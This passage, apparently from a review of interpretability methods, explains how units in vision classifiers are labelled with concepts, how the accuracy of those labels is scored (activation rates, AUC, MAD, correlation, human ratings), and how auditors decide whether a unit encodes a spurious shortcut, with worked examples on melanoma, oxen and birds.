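3. **Verify.** It generates images from each concept separately and computes the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the unit more than 99% of the probe images do.

For one unit of a ResNet-18, the same top-activating images suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards. Only 1% of random probe images would pass the threshold, so 0.26 is still far above chance, perhaps because some of the generated animals with beards also had curly coats.

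On a ResNet-50, the final labels had a mean activation rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect with the same vocabulary. Much of this difference comes from the filter, which discards every hypothesis whose rate is below the initial mean. Recalculating the mean from the rest is bound to raise it. Without the verification step the rate was 73%, and even that figure leaves out the units dropped at the start. Because the threshold is the mean, the filter will also discard some hypotheses even when all of them are good.

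Whether this test can separate two concepts that always appear together in the probe dataset depends on what the generator draws.

### Do masks and generated images remove the confound?

Masks can separate a bird from the lake behind it, but they can't separate two properties of the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of the bird's plumage. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied sparse autoencoder features for which this is a common problem. They gave a language model evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. The results below are for features from one vision model on a dataset of bird species.

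| Evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% |
| Top-activating images with active regions marked | 66.3% |
| The same, plus weakly activating images | 73.0% |
| The same, plus reconstructed images | 74.8% |

The weakly activating images helped much more than the reconstructions, which show what a picture looks like after the feature has been turned up or down. But reconstructions can resolve cases that the other evidence can't. One feature appeared to represent either pale tail feathers, a tail's pose or a bird in flight. Turning it up made the tail whiter and changed little else. The technique is not fully reliable, because the feature, when measured again in the reconstructed image, had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time. It also needs a decoder that can turn the vision model's internal vectors back into pictures.

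In a vision transformer, each patch of the image exchanges information with all the others, so a feature can be active on a patch that did not cause the activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature for despair that is active only when an image shows both spilled pills and a frowning face. Its highest activation was on a patch of floor in the background, so a mask comparison would have associated the feature with the floor. Of the first 100 features in layer 22 of a CLIP model, about 14% were active in places that did not match their cause, though such features were scarce in the early layers. Han and colleagues instead trace an activation back to the patches that produced it. When they added patches to a blank image in order of their contribution, the activation recovered faster than when they added the most active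 patches first.

Generated images can also contain objects that the prompt didn't mention. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces water and that a polar bear appears in snow. Asking for a different setting doesn't always help, since a request for a butterfly in a beehive often produces a butterfly on a flower. If a unit responds to water and a labelling method proposes "duck", the generated ducks would be on water, so the activation rate would be high and the wrong label would pass. The generator learned its associations from photographs, so it is likely to repeat the pairings that caused the error.

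Generators also perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* reports a mean activation rate of 75% on a satellite image classifier, compared with 84% on a scene classifier. The generated satellite pictures looked quite different from real aerial photographs.

Editing a real photograph gives more control, because most of the picture stays the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues remove only the object named in a unit's label and measure how far the activation falls. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) applies a similar idea to the human brain, where a region that seems to respond to one concept may really respond to something that accompanies it. It compares predicted brain responses to images that show the concept, images that show a different concept likely to occur with it, and copies of the first images with the concept edited out.

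To test a labelled unit, an auditor should remove each of the two objects in turn, because removing only one is not enough to distinguish all the possibilities. In the spider example, the results would mean the following.

| What the unit responds to | Web and spider | Web only | Spider only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web | High | High | Low |
| The spider | High | Low | High |
| Either of them | High | High | High |
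| Only both together | High | Low | Low |

The auditor still has to look at the edited pictures, because an editing model that erases a spider may also damage the web. The auditor also has to suspect a particular co-occurring object before erasing it. Contrastive images don't require that guess, so the auditor can use them first to find likely candidates.

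## How the accuracy of labels is tested

Editing pictures tests one unit at a time. To know how far to trust a method's labels in general, researchers have to decide what makes a label correct and then score the labels.

If a label is accurate, the unit should be active when an image shows the named concept and inactive when it doesn't. In an invented example, a unit in a skin-cancer classifier is active on 200 of 10,000 probe images, and those 200 are exactly the images with a scale bar. The table compares three possible labels for this unit.

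| Label | Images with the concept | Unit active on | Images without the concept | Unit active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "scale bar" | 200 | 200 | 9,800 | 0 |
| "dark lines" | 1,000 | 200 | 9,000 | 0 |
| "numbered scale bar" | 50 | 50 | 9,950 | 150 |

The label "dark lines" is too broad. The unit is active only on images with dark lines, but it is inactive on 800 of the 1,000 images that have them, most of which show hairs. The label "numbered scale bar" is too narrow, because the unit is active on every image with a numbered bar but also on 150 others. Those 150 are only 1.5% of the images without a numbered bar, but they are three quarters of the images that activate the unit.

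A unit can be active on many pictures that don't show the concept in its label. Dalal and colleagues found that a unit labelled "skyscraper" was active to some degree on 99.4% of skyscraper pictures, but also on 54.9% of pictures collected for other labels. When they required four skyscraper units to be active together, these figures fell to 80.6% and 13.1%. If one picture in a hundred showed a skyscraper, only about 6% of the pictures that activated all four units would show one.

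Researchers often call the two requirements "recall" and "precision", but disagree on which is which. Dalal and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so recall is the share of concept images that activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, which swaps the two terms.

### Output units with known names

For output units, the class name can serve as the correct label. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Broden's vocabulary contains the names of 267 of these classes. Using Broden's images and vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name to 155 of the 267 units (58.05%) and Network Dissection to 117 (43.82%). Network Dissection also used Broden's human annotations, which should have given it an advantage.

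Exact matches are impossible if the vocabulary lacks the class names. For an ImageNet classifier, Oikarinen and Weng therefore also used a model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how close each label was in meaning to the class name. With Broden's vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.42 for CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect's average rose to 0.53 with 20,000 common words and 0.97 with the class names themselves, so the choice of vocabulary mattered more here than the choice of method.

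Success on output units may not carry over to hidden units, which no one trained to match a named category. The test has another weakness for audits, because it treats the class name as the correct label. If the output unit for "horse" responds partly to a source tag, "horse" counts as correct and "source tag" as an error, so a method could get a perfect score without finding any shortcuts.

### Ratings by people

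For hidden units, researchers have often relied on human ratings of top-activating images. In the example above, these ratings can't distinguish the label "dark lines" from "scale bar".

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests labels across a unit's whole range of activations. Raters say whether each image shows the concept, and the score is the correlation between their answers and the unit's activations. Asking three people about every probe image would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain no examples of the concept because most concepts are rare.

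They therefore select images that are likely to affect the result. SigLIP first estimates how likely each image is to show the concept. The chance of selecting image $x$ is then roughly proportional to

$$|\bar{a}(x) \cdot \bar{c}(x)|$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the unit's activation and $\bar{c}$ is SigLIP's estimate, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The calculation later gives less weight to images that had a high chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. This took about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

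Rater errors are the other difficulty. In a trial on five units with clear concepts, raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images show a concept, a rater with this error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to account for the concept's rarity. A majority vote would treat either two or three "yes" answers out of three as a definite "yes", but with a prior probability of 1%, two raise the probability that the concept is present to only 6%, and three raise it to 75%.

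The two improvements cut the cost of the full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations produced the best labels overall for the two vision models tested, ahead of newer methods that use language models. This result is better evidence than ratings of top-activating images, but Linear Explanations had some advantage because it chooses concepts to predict activations over all images, which is close to what the study measures. One version of it also learns from SigLIP, which helps to select the study's images.

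### Artificial units with a known answer

Because real neurons come without correct labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units to test MAIA. Each unit combines an object detector, which detects a concept described in text, with a segmentation model, which marks where the object is. The unit's activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is present. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third group responds to a concept only when another is also present, such as a dog with a leash.

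Human judges saw the correct label with two descriptions and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to a human expert's in 53%. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%. These figures rank the methods but don't measure how often a description was right, since the judges had to choose one even if both were poor.

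Artificial units that respond only when two concepts appear together, such as a dog and a leash, are especially relevant to audits, because a label that mentions only the dog is too broad in the same way as a label that names an object and omits its background. But artificial units are limited to simple concepts that the detector can recognise, and real units may respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

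For real units, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether labels predict activations on new images. They took labels from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all 42 prompts, the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it worst. If a label is good, images from the best-fitting prompts should activate the unit most, and images from the worst-fitting prompts should activate it least. If all three labels miss what the unit responds to, perhaps none of the 42 images will show it.

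### CoSy: comparing generated images with real ones

CoSy, short for "Concept Synthesis", also tests labels on generated images but can score each label separately. Kopf and colleagues designed it to work with any text label, including those for which no annotated photographs exist. It has three steps.

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws pictures of the label.
2. The program records the unit's activation on these pictures and on a control set of real photographs, usually validation images from the dataset on which the network was trained.
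3. It compares the two sets of activations.

CoSy uses two measures for the comparison. The first is the AUC, as in INVERT, which here is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control image. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD):

$$MAD = \frac{\text{mean on generated pictures} - \text{mean on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

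If the unit's mean activation is 1.6 on the generated images and 0.4 on the control images, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the MAD is 4. The AUC is less sensitive to a few extreme images, but unlike the MAD, which has no upper limit, it cannot exceed 1, so it may fail to separate several good labels.

Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers. Correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy thus separates correct labels from random ones, but real labelling errors are usually closer to the truth than a random class name, so they are harder to detect.

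In the first CoSy benchmark, on layers near the output of six networks, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN's were between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from chance. Kopf and colleagues attribute this partly to labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", which are difficult for an image generator to illustrate. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the generator could not illustrate it. In a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in the earlier layers.

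### LINE's scores and the shared image generator

Zaigrajew and colleagues published newer scores for 100 units from each of six networks. The table gives the average scores, along with a correlation measured on real images.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

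The averages are somewhat unfair to Describe-and-Dissect, because its code had a bug that affected vision transformers, and two of the six networks were vision transformers. On the four convolutional networks, its average AUC was 0.83, close to INVERT's 0.84. The scores of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT may also be lower than they need to be. Kopf and colleagues had added the names of the dataset's classes to the two methods' vocabularies, which raised their scores, and Zaigrajew and colleagues removed these additions. On the same layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two methods scored 0.95 and 0.96 in the earlier benchmark and 0.87 and 0.88 in the newer one, although the samples of units differed.

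A more serious objection is that LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. LINE searches for text whose generated pictures strongly activate the unit, and CoSy then tests that text with pictures from the same generator, so a label could score well because of a quirk in how the generator draws it. To check this, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with another generator, FLUX.1, and left CoSy unchanged. LINE's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. Its correlation on real images was nearly the same (0.046).

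The shared generator therefore explains only a small part of LINE's lead. LINE would keep another advantage with a different generator, because it selects labels by how strongly the pictures generated from them activate the neuron, which is almost what CoSy measures. Choosing the best class name from LINE's initial scoreboard, before the language model had proposed anything, gave an AUC of 0.90. Two generators may also share a bias, such as drawing ducks on water, and a label that benefits from it would pass with either.

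### Correlation with simulated activations

The correlation in the table comes from a test on real photographs. SigLIP receives only the label and rates how well it fits each image. These ratings serve as simulated activations, and the score is their Pearson correlation with the unit's real activations:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is the simulated one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. A score of 1 means the label predicts the rises and falls in activation perfectly, and 0 means the simulated and real activations have no linear relationship.

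Zaigrajew and colleagues print their scores multiplied by ten, so the 0.47 they list for LINE is a correlation of 0.047. For a single unit, a correlation of that size would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in activations (0.047² ≈ 0.002). LINE has the highest average score, but even its labels are of very little use for predicting how active a unit will be on most images.

CLIP-Dissect scored 0.024 in this study, compared with 0.19 and 0.24 in the two earlier comparisons of this kind. These scores are not directly comparable, because the studies used different units and may have converted the image–text model's output into predictions differently. The ranking within this study also depends on which networks are included. On the four convolutional networks, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056.

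CoSy's scores were only weakly related to these correlations. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's three best concepts for each unit of a ResNet-18 into one label, the average correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.097, while the AUC rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. The additional concepts seem to describe activations that a single concept did not cover and that the AUC barely reflects.

Simulation can give a correct label a low score if SigLIP doesn't recognise the concept. For example, the label "scale bar" would score badly if SigLIP often failed to detect thin bars.

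### What happens when a label is made too broad or too narrow

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues describe nearly all these tests within one framework. Each test compares two lists of numbers, one with the unit's activations and one that records where the concept is present. Tests differ in four ways:

- the measure of agreement between the lists;
- the source of the second list, which may be annotations, raters, a model or the prompts given to an image generator;
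- whether they compare whole images or smaller parts, such as pixels;
- the probe images, which should be different from those used to produce the labels.

The framework covers tests from 19 earlier studies and allows the measures to be examined separately. The two tests mentioned earlier for INVERT and CLIP-Dissect come from this study. One test deletes a concept from half of its images to imitate a label that is too narrow. The other adds the concept to random other images, until it has twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad. Either change should lower the score.

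Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. They counted a drop in score if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often scores on the most relevant measures dropped for real units.

| Measure | Example of use | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that show the concept | Ratings of top-activating images | 98.7% | 0% |
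| AUC | INVERT, CoSy | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| MAD | CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| WPMI | CLIP-Dissect | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | Simulated activations | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of units in every test. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as the IoU.

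Most failures occur because concepts are rare. When the simulated units were active on at least a tenth of the images, most measures dropped for both kinds of error. The scale bar example illustrates the rare case with a unit that is active on only 2% of images. The scores below assume that the unit's activation is either 0 or 1 and that ties count as half in the AUC.

| Label | Share of active images with the concept | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
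|---|---|---|---|---|
| "scale bar" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "dark lines" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| "numbered scale bar" | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The label "numbered scale bar" misses three quarters of the images that activate the unit, yet its AUC is 0.99. Each image with a numbered bar ranks above the 9,800 images without any scale bar, so ties with the 150 images that have an unnumbered bar make little difference. The IoU and the correlation are much lower because they give full weight to those 150 images.

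Tests with generated images are poor at detecting labels that are too narrow. They treat the generated images as examples of the concept and all control images as counterexamples, although some control images may well show the concept. Measures such as the AUC and MAD suit these tests because a few such control images hardly affect them, but for the same reason they hardly change when a label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images to check whether the concept activates the unit, and real images to check whether the concept is present when the unit is active.

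Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure ranked correct pairs of units and labels above incorrect ones, using units with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, CoSy's form of the AUC 0.76 and the MAD 0.70. They advise against relying too heavily on this ranking of the measures, because most of the units were output units. Passing the two checks is only a minimum requirement, since a measure that passes both could still be misleading in other ways.

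### Which errors hide a shortcut

Labels that are too broad are probably the biggest concern for someone looking for shortcuts. Oikarinen and colleagues count a label as too broad when all the top-activating images share its concept but the concept does not always activate the unit. "Fiddler crab" would be too broad for the sand unit described earlier, because a crab on a plain table would not activate it. That label hides the unit's response to sand, whereas a narrow label such as "numbered scale bar" would at least draw attention to scale bars.

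If a polysemantic unit responds to both horses and source tags, the label "horse" is too narrow and hides the shortcut. CoSy could still give this label a high score because generated images of horses would activate the unit. A low correlation on real images might reveal the problem if enough of them contained the tag.

Ratings of top-activating images cannot reveal that a unit labelled "crab" actually responds to sand. CoSy can, but only if its image generator produces crabs away from sand, and correlation can if the probe dataset includes such crabs. For a unit that already looks suspicious, editing the sand out of a real photograph is a more direct check.

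None of these benchmarks scores labels specifically on units that carry spurious concepts. If such units are uncommon, their labels can be inaccurate while the average score stays high. For example, if 3 of 100 units carried spurious concepts and their labels scored no better than chance, an average AUC of 0.95 would fall only to about 0.94.

Zaigrajew and colleagues applied LINE to features from *Salient ImageNet*, a study that separated spurious features from those that belong to the class. They compared the resulting pictures with pictures from other methods but did not measure how often the labels were correct.

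Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on a network trained to recognise four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared with one kind of background. MAIA examined 50 units and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier that used only those 22 got 83.7% of images right when the backgrounds were switched, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. MAIA's experiments evidently helped separate reliable units from spurious ones, but the result measures how well it chose units, not how well it worded their labels.

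Researchers could test labels directly by planting a mark in the training images, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test other kinds of explanation. If a unit then came to respond to the mark, its correct label would be a spurious concept that the researchers already knew.

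## When a labelled unit counts as spurious

When researchers plant a mark in the training images, they know in advance that a unit responding to it is spurious. In an ordinary audit, even an accurate label isn't enough to tell whether a unit is spurious, since a "wheel" unit can be good evidence for a sports car but a shortcut for an ox. To flag a unit, auditors therefore also need to judge which concepts belong to the class and measure how much the classifier uses the unit to predict that class.

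### Four reasons for calling a concept spurious

Researchers disagree about what makes a concept spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. Most relied on one or more of four other ideas about which features a model should use.

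| A model should use only features that... | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| hold on new data | 44% |
| are relevant to the task | 36% |
| do no social or ethical harm | 28% |
| a person would use | 18% |

Sometimes all four lead to the same verdict. Bell and Wang discuss a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that learned to use a metal token technicians place on the patient. The token's position and the rate of pneumonia both varied between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position won't predict pneumonia at a new hospital, no doctor would rely on it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

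Flowers in photographs of insects are a less clear case. A flower is not part of a bee, so it fails the test of relevance. But bees also visit flowers outside the dataset, and a person looking at a blurred photograph might well take the flower as a hint. Two auditors could disagree about whether a "flower" unit that supports the class "bee" is spurious, even if both read the label correctly, so it helps to record the reason along with the flag.

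### Searching the labels for a word

The simplest rule is to flag every unit whose label contains a chosen word. Hernandez and colleagues used this rule to find 142 face units in 12 networks trained on images with blurred faces, compared with 213 in ordinary networks. Blurring removed only about a third of the face units. Some of the remaining units responded mainly to women's faces, and others mainly to Asian faces.

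A keyword was nearly enough for this audit because the question was whether the networks could still detect faces at all. Finding shortcuts takes more than a keyword search. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a network on ten classes and wrote the class name in the corner of half the training images. They then searched the labels of 1,024 units for "text", "word" and "letter", and found 300 matches. They didn't have to judge whether the writing was spurious because they had added it themselves, but the search could not show which of the 300 units mattered, so they measured each unit's effect on accuracy before deciding which to delete. In a road-sign classifier, the same search would also match many legitimate units.

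### Lists of valid and spurious concepts

Dreyer and colleagues make the judgement explicit by writing two lists for a class, one of valid concepts ($V$) and one of spurious concepts ($S$). SemanticLens then gives each unit $k$ two alignment scores, using the same score as for labelling:

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{t \in V} \text{score}(t, k) \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{t \in S} \text{score}(t, k)$$

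Suppose a unit's best match on the spurious list for "ox" is "cart", with a similarity of 0.27, and its best match on the valid list is "hooves", with a similarity of 0.20. Subtracting its similarity to the empty template, say 0.22, gives a spurious score of 0.05 and a valid score of −0.02. An auditor would flag this unit if it matters for the class. A unit that responds to oxen pulling carts might have two positive scores. If both scores are negative, somebody has to look at the unit's images.

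To measure how much the model uses each unit, Dreyer and colleagues trace the class output back through the network and calculate the unit's share of it. In the ox audit, they ignored units whose share stayed below 2.8% on every test image. The list of valid concepts included curved horns, hooves and a wide muzzle, and the list of spurious ones included grassland, carts, wheels, people and watermarks.

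The audited network, a ResNet-50, used units for horns and rough fur to recognise oxen, but also units for palm trees, Indian people and carts. Many of ImageNet's ox pictures evidently show farm work in India. To test whether these concepts affected the output, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained them but no ox. They then calculated an AUC, here the probability that a real ox photograph gets a higher "ox" output than a generated picture. The AUC was above 0.98 for each concept alone, so the network still separated the two kinds of picture well. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was in the network's top five classes for more than half of these pictures.

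The same audit of a VGG-16 found units for carts and savanna but none for palm trees. In the generated pictures, replacing savanna with palm trees raised the "ox" output much more in the ResNet than in the VGG. The alignment scores therefore correctly predicted a difference in behaviour between two networks trained on the same data.

Dreyer and colleagues then examined 26 more ImageNet classes, this time with lists of valid concepts only. None of the classes relied on valid concepts alone. For example, snow mattered for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver".

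This result depends on the lists of valid concepts, which are inconsistent. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", and the one for "pier" includes "open water view". Yet snow is not valid for a shovel, although people use shovels to clear it, and grassland is spurious for an ox. Because the lists accept some surroundings as valid, it is more striking that no class passed. But a list of about fifteen phrases is bound to omit some real properties of an object, and a unit can score low because it is polysemantic or responds to an abstract texture. The audit is good evidence that classifiers commonly use context, but weaker evidence about how much of that context is a problem.

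### The melanoma audit

Dreyer and colleagues drew much of the valid list for the skin-cancer classifier, which separates melanoma from "other", from medical guidelines. They turned dermatologists' ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving) into entries such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and added signs of harmless lesions such as "regular border". They took the spurious concepts from earlier studies: hairs, plasters, red skin, rulers, skin markings and dark image corners.

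The audit found units for three of the spurious concepts. The units for red skin and blue plasters strongly supported the diagnosis "other". The scale-bar unit mattered for both diagnoses, but slightly more for melanoma.

How urgent a flag is depends on which class the concept pushes the classifier towards. A scale bar that pushes it towards melanoma is likely to cause a false alarm, as in the test by Winkler and colleagues, but a blue plaster that pushes it towards "other" could make it miss a cancer. An auditor of this network should therefore probably start with plasters and red skin, although scale bars are the better-known problem.

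Red skin is also the most debatable entry on the list. Dreyer and colleagues treat it as background that should not influence the result. But redness can be a sign of inflammation, and a dermatologist might accept it as evidence for some of the conditions grouped under "other".

### Rare concepts with large weights

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* tries to do without lists. It studies vision transformers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate part of the transformer's computation with features that are rarely active. These features can be labelled like units. The transcoder's weights are fixed after training, so a researcher can calculate the connection $w_{s \to t}$ from feature $s$ to feature $t$ without running any images. Some features have a strong connection but are hardly ever active together, so the method multiplies the weight by the probability that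 both are active:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0) \cdot w_{s \to t}$$

This adjusted weight is a reasonable measure of how much the model uses a concept. Across 50 ImageNet classes, disabling the ten concepts with the highest adjusted weights for each class cut a CLIP model's accuracy from 60% to 22%. Disabling the ten with the highest unadjusted weights cut it only to 48%.

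To audit a class, the method finds the feature with the most influence on the class output. It then counts how often each other feature is active alongside it on pictures of that class from three datasets. Frequency and weight together determine whether a feature counts as spurious.

| Active together on pictures of the class | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom | High | Spurious |
| Often | High | Causal |
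| Often | Low | Not discriminative |

The rule is based on the idea that a feature rarely seen with a class should have little influence on it. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule picked out "graffiti" for "freight car" and "bird feeder" for "hummingbird". Both agree with an earlier study by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), *Spurious Features Everywhere*.

These examples suit the rule because most pictures of the class lack the spurious concept. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. The rule should fail when the concept is almost always present. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that Bell and Wang discuss, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. If a hair-colour classifier relied on a feature for women's faces, that feature would be active on nearly every picture of a blond person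 and have a high weight, so the rule would classify it as causal.

Grass would probably pass as a causal feature of cows for the same reason. The method combines three datasets to avoid the bias of any one of them, but all three consist largely of ordinary photographs, and most photographs of cows show them standing on grass. This is a serious weakness because a feature that nearly always accompanies the class is also especially useful to a network during training.

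The rule can also make the opposite mistake and flag valid but rare features as spurious. For example, a feature for an unusual coat colour in a dog class would rarely be active but could rightly have a high weight.

The paper acknowledges that its graphs of connected concepts don't fully capture causal relations and that a person still has to interpret the concepts. Its method for removing background features from a waterbird classifier was different. That method compared training images with water and land backgrounds, which requires somebody to have identified the background as the problem.

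### Concepts that trigger the class on their own

Neuhaus and colleagues use a criterion based on the model's behaviour. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the model predict the class when the class object is absent. They don't object to every use of context, since people use it too.

Their candidates were combinations of units in the last layer before the output. For each one, a person looked at five training images, maps of the important regions, and an artificial image optimised to activate the combination. The person marked the combination as spurious only if the artificial image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images contained that thing, and the important regions lay mostly off the object. Reviewing all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained.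 An earlier study with a looser criterion, based mainly on whether the important regions lay off the object, found 630 features in 357 classes. The two studies also used different networks and candidates, so the criterion explains only part of the difference.

Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that showed a spurious feature without the class object. Several classifiers labelled pictures of bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the classes. For their published test set, they kept only pictures that at least two of four classifiers wrongly assigned to the class linked to the spurious feature. The set therefore shows that these features can make a classifier predict the class, but not how often they do.

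The behavioural criterion can catch shortcuts that are nearly always present, which the frequency rule misses. In many of ImageNet's test images for "puck" and "balance beam", cropping has removed the object. A classifier that recognises a puck from the rest of the scene gets these images right, so the shortcut raises ordinary accuracy even though it is harmful under the behavioural criterion.

But some shortcuts cause errors even though they don't trigger the class alone. In the ox audit, palm trees, carts and Indian people each had little effect until they appeared together. A classifier may also need a background that isn't enough by itself to trigger the class. Neuhaus and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network failed to recognise a cow on a beach because the grass was missing. Such a network might never label an empty meadow "cow", and the test would then not flag grass as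 spurious.

### People and language models as judges

The remaining option is to show people the concepts and ask which are spurious. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, did this with concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a set of understandable concepts and then calculate the class from those scores. Six computer science students marked the spurious concepts in models that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds or cats from dogs.

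One type of model represented its concepts as image patches, and the other as text. The students agreed much more about the patches.

| Task | Agreement on image patches | Agreement on text |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 97.9% | 51.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 82.4% | 44.8% |

Enouen and Galhotra don't explain how they calculated agreement. If they counted matching yes-or-no answers, agreement on text was about what coin tosses would give. The instructions may explain some of the gap between patches and text. For patches, the students had to mark concepts that did not focus on the right object, which they could check by looking. For text, they had to judge whether a concept seemed irrelevant or non-causal. Auditors face the same difficulty with labelled units as the students did with text, so they should look at a unit's images before deciding whether to flag it.

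Enouen and Galhotra also gave the text concepts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old language model in 2025. They instructed it to treat a concept as spurious if it was not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and not causally related to what the object is, though it could be correlated with the class through bias in the dataset. The model marked more concepts as spurious than the students did on average.

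The language model's choices were about as useful as the students'. Enouen and Galhotra retrained each vision model to avoid the marked concepts and measured its accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. For birds, this accuracy rose from 25.8% to 51.9% with the students' choices and to 58.3% with the language model's. For cats and dogs, it rose from 84.5% to 89.3% with the students' choices and to 87.5% with the language model's. The bird results varied so much between runs that the difference there means little. These were also easy cases for a language model, because the known shortcuts were backgrounds such as water and forest, which are clearly not parts of a bird.

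A larger problem for audits is that both the students and the language model judged each concept once for the whole task. That works when the classes are two kinds of bird, since a beach is part of neither. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, "wheel" would get a single verdict for both sports cars and oxen. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge this limitation. An auditor could avoid it by asking about each unit separately for each class, at least for the classes that the unit strongly influences.

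The definition in the instructions is also too narrow for some tasks. A scene classifier is supposed to recognise the surroundings, and there may be no single object whose attributes count.

### Grass, hair and dark skin

Grass is the standard example of a spurious concept for cows, but only some of the rules would flag it. The language model's instructions clearly exclude grass, and a list like the one for "ox" would too. Under the frequency rule, grass would probably count as causal, and under the behavioural criterion it might count as harmless. Relying on grass matters less for a camera that watches a single pasture, where cows hardly ever appear without it, than for a program that sorts holiday photographs, which will include cows on beaches.

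A unit with a valid label can also depend on grass. In the ox audit, Dreyer and colleagues found an important unit that matched "long fur" but depended on grass units in the layer below. They concluded that it responded to long-furred animals on green grass. An auditor who checked only the label against the lists would have approved the unit.

The melanoma audit lists hair on skin images as spurious, and Enouen and Galhotra also treat it as spurious in their own skin-lesion data. But hair, unlike a ruler, is part of the patient, and whether it counts as a physical attribute of the object depends on whether the object is the lesion or the skin around it. Hair might also give the network information about the patient's age, sex or body part, which a doctor may legitimately consider. Flagging it is still safer, because hair is an unreliable source of that information and someone may shave the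 skin before taking the picture. But this is a medical judgement, which frequency and weight cannot replace.

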